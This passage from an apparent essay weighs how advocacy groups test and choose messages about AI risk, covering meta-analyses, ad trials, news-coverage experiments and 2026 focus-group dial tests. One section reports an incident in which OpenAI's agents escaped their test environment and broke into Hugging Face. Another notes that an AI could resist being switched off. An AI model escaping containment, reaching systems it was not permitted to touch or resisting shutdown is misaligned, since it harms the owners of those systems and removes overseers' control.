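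Testing more messages on the same number of people doesn't help much. With a spread of 0.1, four messages with 400 readers each would give a gain of 16%, and sixteen with 100 readers each would give 20%, the same as eight. A study of 40 messages with 300 readers each would raise the gain to 33%, but recruitment would cost about $99,000, and somebody would have to write 40 good messages. The larger study would beat the eight-message test only if the organisation had more than about $780,000 left for outreach after paying for it.

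Political campaigns face the same choice with more money. The researchers who analyzed the Swayable archive of ads simulated campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million. The best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on testing if the spread in the ads' effects was about half the average effect, as they had found, and nothing if it was 1% of the average.

These calculations also assume that a message that does 20% better in a survey does 20% better in the world. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the ads' effects in surveys were about 100 times their estimated effects in real campaigns. The 20% advantage would remain if every message's effect shrank by the same proportion, but nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. Boring messages may lose more of their effect, because people in a survey have to read the whole text, while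 on social media most readers may stop at the first line.

### Cheaper ways to choose

The square root of the reliability is also the correlation between the test results and the messages' true effects, which is 0.69 in the example with a spread of 0.1. The formula can therefore estimate the gain from any other way of choosing a message if we replace this correlation with that method's own. A free method with a correlation of only 0.25 would still give a gain of 7%, and an organisation with a small budget should probably use it.

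Measuring what people think instead of waiting to see what they do can save money. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation between messages. The messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether the studies had measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This conflicts with the petition experiments, where supplying facts was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. O'Keefe's evidence covers far more studies, but the petition experiments measured both outcomes in the same people, on causes closer to AI risk. An organisation that wants signatures would therefore be safer testing its arguments by how many signatures they get.

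Asking people which message they find most persuasive takes even less effort, but it works badly. O'Keefe also reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message that people rated as more persuasive was actually more effective in only 58% of them, just short of being significantly better than chance. If the improvement is real, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. But across 35 studies that allowed researchers to rank messages by both rated and actual persuasiveness, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, which would make the ratings useless.

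People who rate a message highly are more likely to do what it recommends, with a correlation of 0.41 in one pooled analysis. Many researchers had therefore believed that ratings could be used to choose between messages, but the correlation compares people, not messages. Smokers who are about to quit will probably find any anti-smoking ad convincing, while committed smokers will find none of them convincing. If the first group then quits and the second doesn't, ratings will correlate strongly with quitting even if none of the ads had any effect. Similarly, someone already worried about AI may rate every essay on the subject highly.

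Organisations still test messages about AI by asking people which ones they find most compelling. For the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers did this by showing American voters anonymous quotes from prominent people with strong opinions on AI. The answers are useful for learning what voters already agree with, but they are weak evidence about which quote would change anyone's mind.

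A climate campaign illustrates the difference. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest movement Extinction Rebellion on a trial with over 350,000 Facebook users near Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Each user saw an ad for a local climate talk. The ad either made a polite request or told people to act, and showed a protest, a flood or a diverse group of people. Earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite requests, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). But the ads that told people to act got more clicks, and they did best with a picture of a flood.

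The focus groups and the Facebook users were different people, so the trial doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own reactions. Someone might also click on an ad because it annoys them. In LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar warns that clicking isn't the same as turning up, and the trial couldn't measure attendance. Shreedhar has also said that asking nicely "backfires", but every user saw an ad, so the trial shows only that the polite ads did worse than the other ads.

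The results also varied by place. The ads did best in Birmingham and worst in Cardiff, although Cardiff has the higher flood risk. Shreedhar recommends testing by location. This is expensive if every test needs its own survey, but Extinction Rebellion had already scheduled the talks and needed to advertise them. An organisation that is already buying ads can assign several versions at random and compare them for little extra money. However, it only learns which version gets clicks, and it may want to know which one leaves people more concerned.

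Experience doesn't seem to make staff better at predicting which arguments will persuade people. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups tried to predict the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues. They did no better than members of the public.

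### Reach through news coverage

Instead of improving the message, a campaign can reach more people, and news coverage can do this without an advertising budget. King, Schneer and White (2017) measured the effects of news coverage in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, and in each experiment two to five of them agreed to publish articles on the same subject, such as a particular question about immigration or water. The researchers picked two similar weeks and randomly chose which one the articles would run in. They did this 35 times, across 11 policy areas.

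The articles led Americans to write about 13,000 more social media posts on the policy area over the week. This was 63% of a normal day's posts, or about 10% of a normal week's. The effect had faded by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles took, although some of that shift may have come from people who already agreed and now had a reason to post.

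Each experiment added about three articles, so one article in a fairly small outlet produced over 4,000 posts. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of articles, persuading one more outlet to join would increase it by about a third. That is more than the 20% increase an organisation could expect from the message test with a spread of 0.1.

The comparison is limited because King, Schneer and White counted posts rather than measuring concern, and AI wasn't one of their subjects. They also needed nearly five years to build enough trust for the outlets to cooperate. An advocacy group doesn't need to control when articles appear, but it needs journalists to think the story is worth covering, and money can't reliably buy that. The argument may matter more to the journalist deciding whether to run the story than to its readers.

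### Message tests in 2026

Recent tests of messages about AI are mostly small and qualitative. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

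Between the two rounds, more details emerged about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second script described the incident instead of quoting the executives. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says participants no longer found future dangers implausible.

This is a promising idea for a randomized trial, but the dial tests can't show how much the story contributed. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The two rounds also took place weeks apart. A dial records how people react to a message, which may predict the message's effect no better than other ratings do. If the story did work better, that may be because it gave people new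 evidence, since most participants hadn't heard of the incident. In that case, an organisation might gain more by keeping its text up to date than by polishing the argument.

Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If a campaign's only goal is to get those policies adopted, making people more concerned about extinction may help little.

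FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) had a different goal and judged messages mainly by what people understood afterwards, using survey experiments, focus groups and interviews. One message defined AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data but isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In the focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this definition.

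FrameWorks Institute counts the reassurance as a success because it wants people to think about bias and other current harms from AI. But an AI doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a goal or resist being switched off, so the message doesn't answer the usual arguments for extinction risk. People apparently became less worried for a reason that has little to do with whether the danger is real. A test that measured only concern would have shown the drop but not the misunderstanding behind it.

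### Choosing by accuracy

If serious texts are about equally persuasive, an organisation can choose the most accurate one and lose almost no persuasive effect. It would lose about 1% of the average effect by ignoring persuasiveness if the spread is 0.02 points, but 50% if the spread is 0.2. The case for choosing by accuracy alone therefore partly depends on the exposure explanation being right.

An experiment on German news readers gives another reason to care about accuracy. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) showed volunteers a copy of the news site Focus Online with either a true story or a false version of it. One true story said crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false version said it had risen. Later, 68.5% of those who saw the true story correctly said crime had fallen, compared with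 35.2% of those who saw the false one. The gap was still 24 percentage points when the story appeared as paid content from an invented site called TruthExpress. The researchers told everyone the truth afterwards.

The stories had almost no effect on attitudes, such as how safe people felt walking alone after dark, or on policy preferences. The same pattern appeared in three further experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap. Both versions of a story were about the same topic, so comparing them isolates the effect of the content. The content had a large effect on what people believed to be true and almost none on how they felt about it.

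This is roughly what the exposure explanation predicts for concern, though the stories were only a few sentences long and people can infer little about their own street from a national crime figure. If AI risk texts work the same way, an exaggerated claim would mislead many readers without worrying them any more than an accurate one would. It would also give critics something to correct.

A deeper objection to relying on exposure is that if a serious text raises concern whatever reasons it gives, an equally serious text about an imaginary danger might raise it just as much. The rise in concern is then no evidence that the reasons are good. Advocates can't cite thousands of newly worried readers as a sign that the case for AI risk is sound, and readers worried by an essay should still ask whether its argument holds up. The objection doesn't show that the reasons are bad, since good arguments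 would have the same effect if readers weren't weighing them. But it does give the writer more responsibility, because readers who take a careful-looking case as a sign that somebody has checked the facts are trusting the writer to have done so.

The choice of argument could still matter for other reasons, such as the risk that a text backfires. This seems unlikely among competent texts that argue for AI risk. Even with a spread of 0.2 points, the worst of eight messages would typically still raise concern by about 0.2 points. The texts that have lowered people's worry are of other kinds, such as the AI Impacts page with counterarguments and FrameWorks Institute's definition. An organisation can avoid most of these by reading its own text carefully, but a small test might catch a passage that reassures people by accident.

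A text can also fail to make people act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* bases this point on Social Change Lab's trial, in which extinction was the harm that mobilised people least. It adds that PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew only about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. The trial is much better evidence than the protest, because a small turnout could have many causes besides the message, but the trial only helps with choosing which danger to describe first.

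An organisation can screen messages for accuracy before testing how persuasive they are. For example, it could write sixteen messages, have people who know the subject discard the less accurate half, and test the remaining eight. If accuracy is unrelated to persuasiveness and the spread is 0.1 points, discarding eight messages before the test would lose about 5% of the average effect and halve the number of people the organisation had to recruit.
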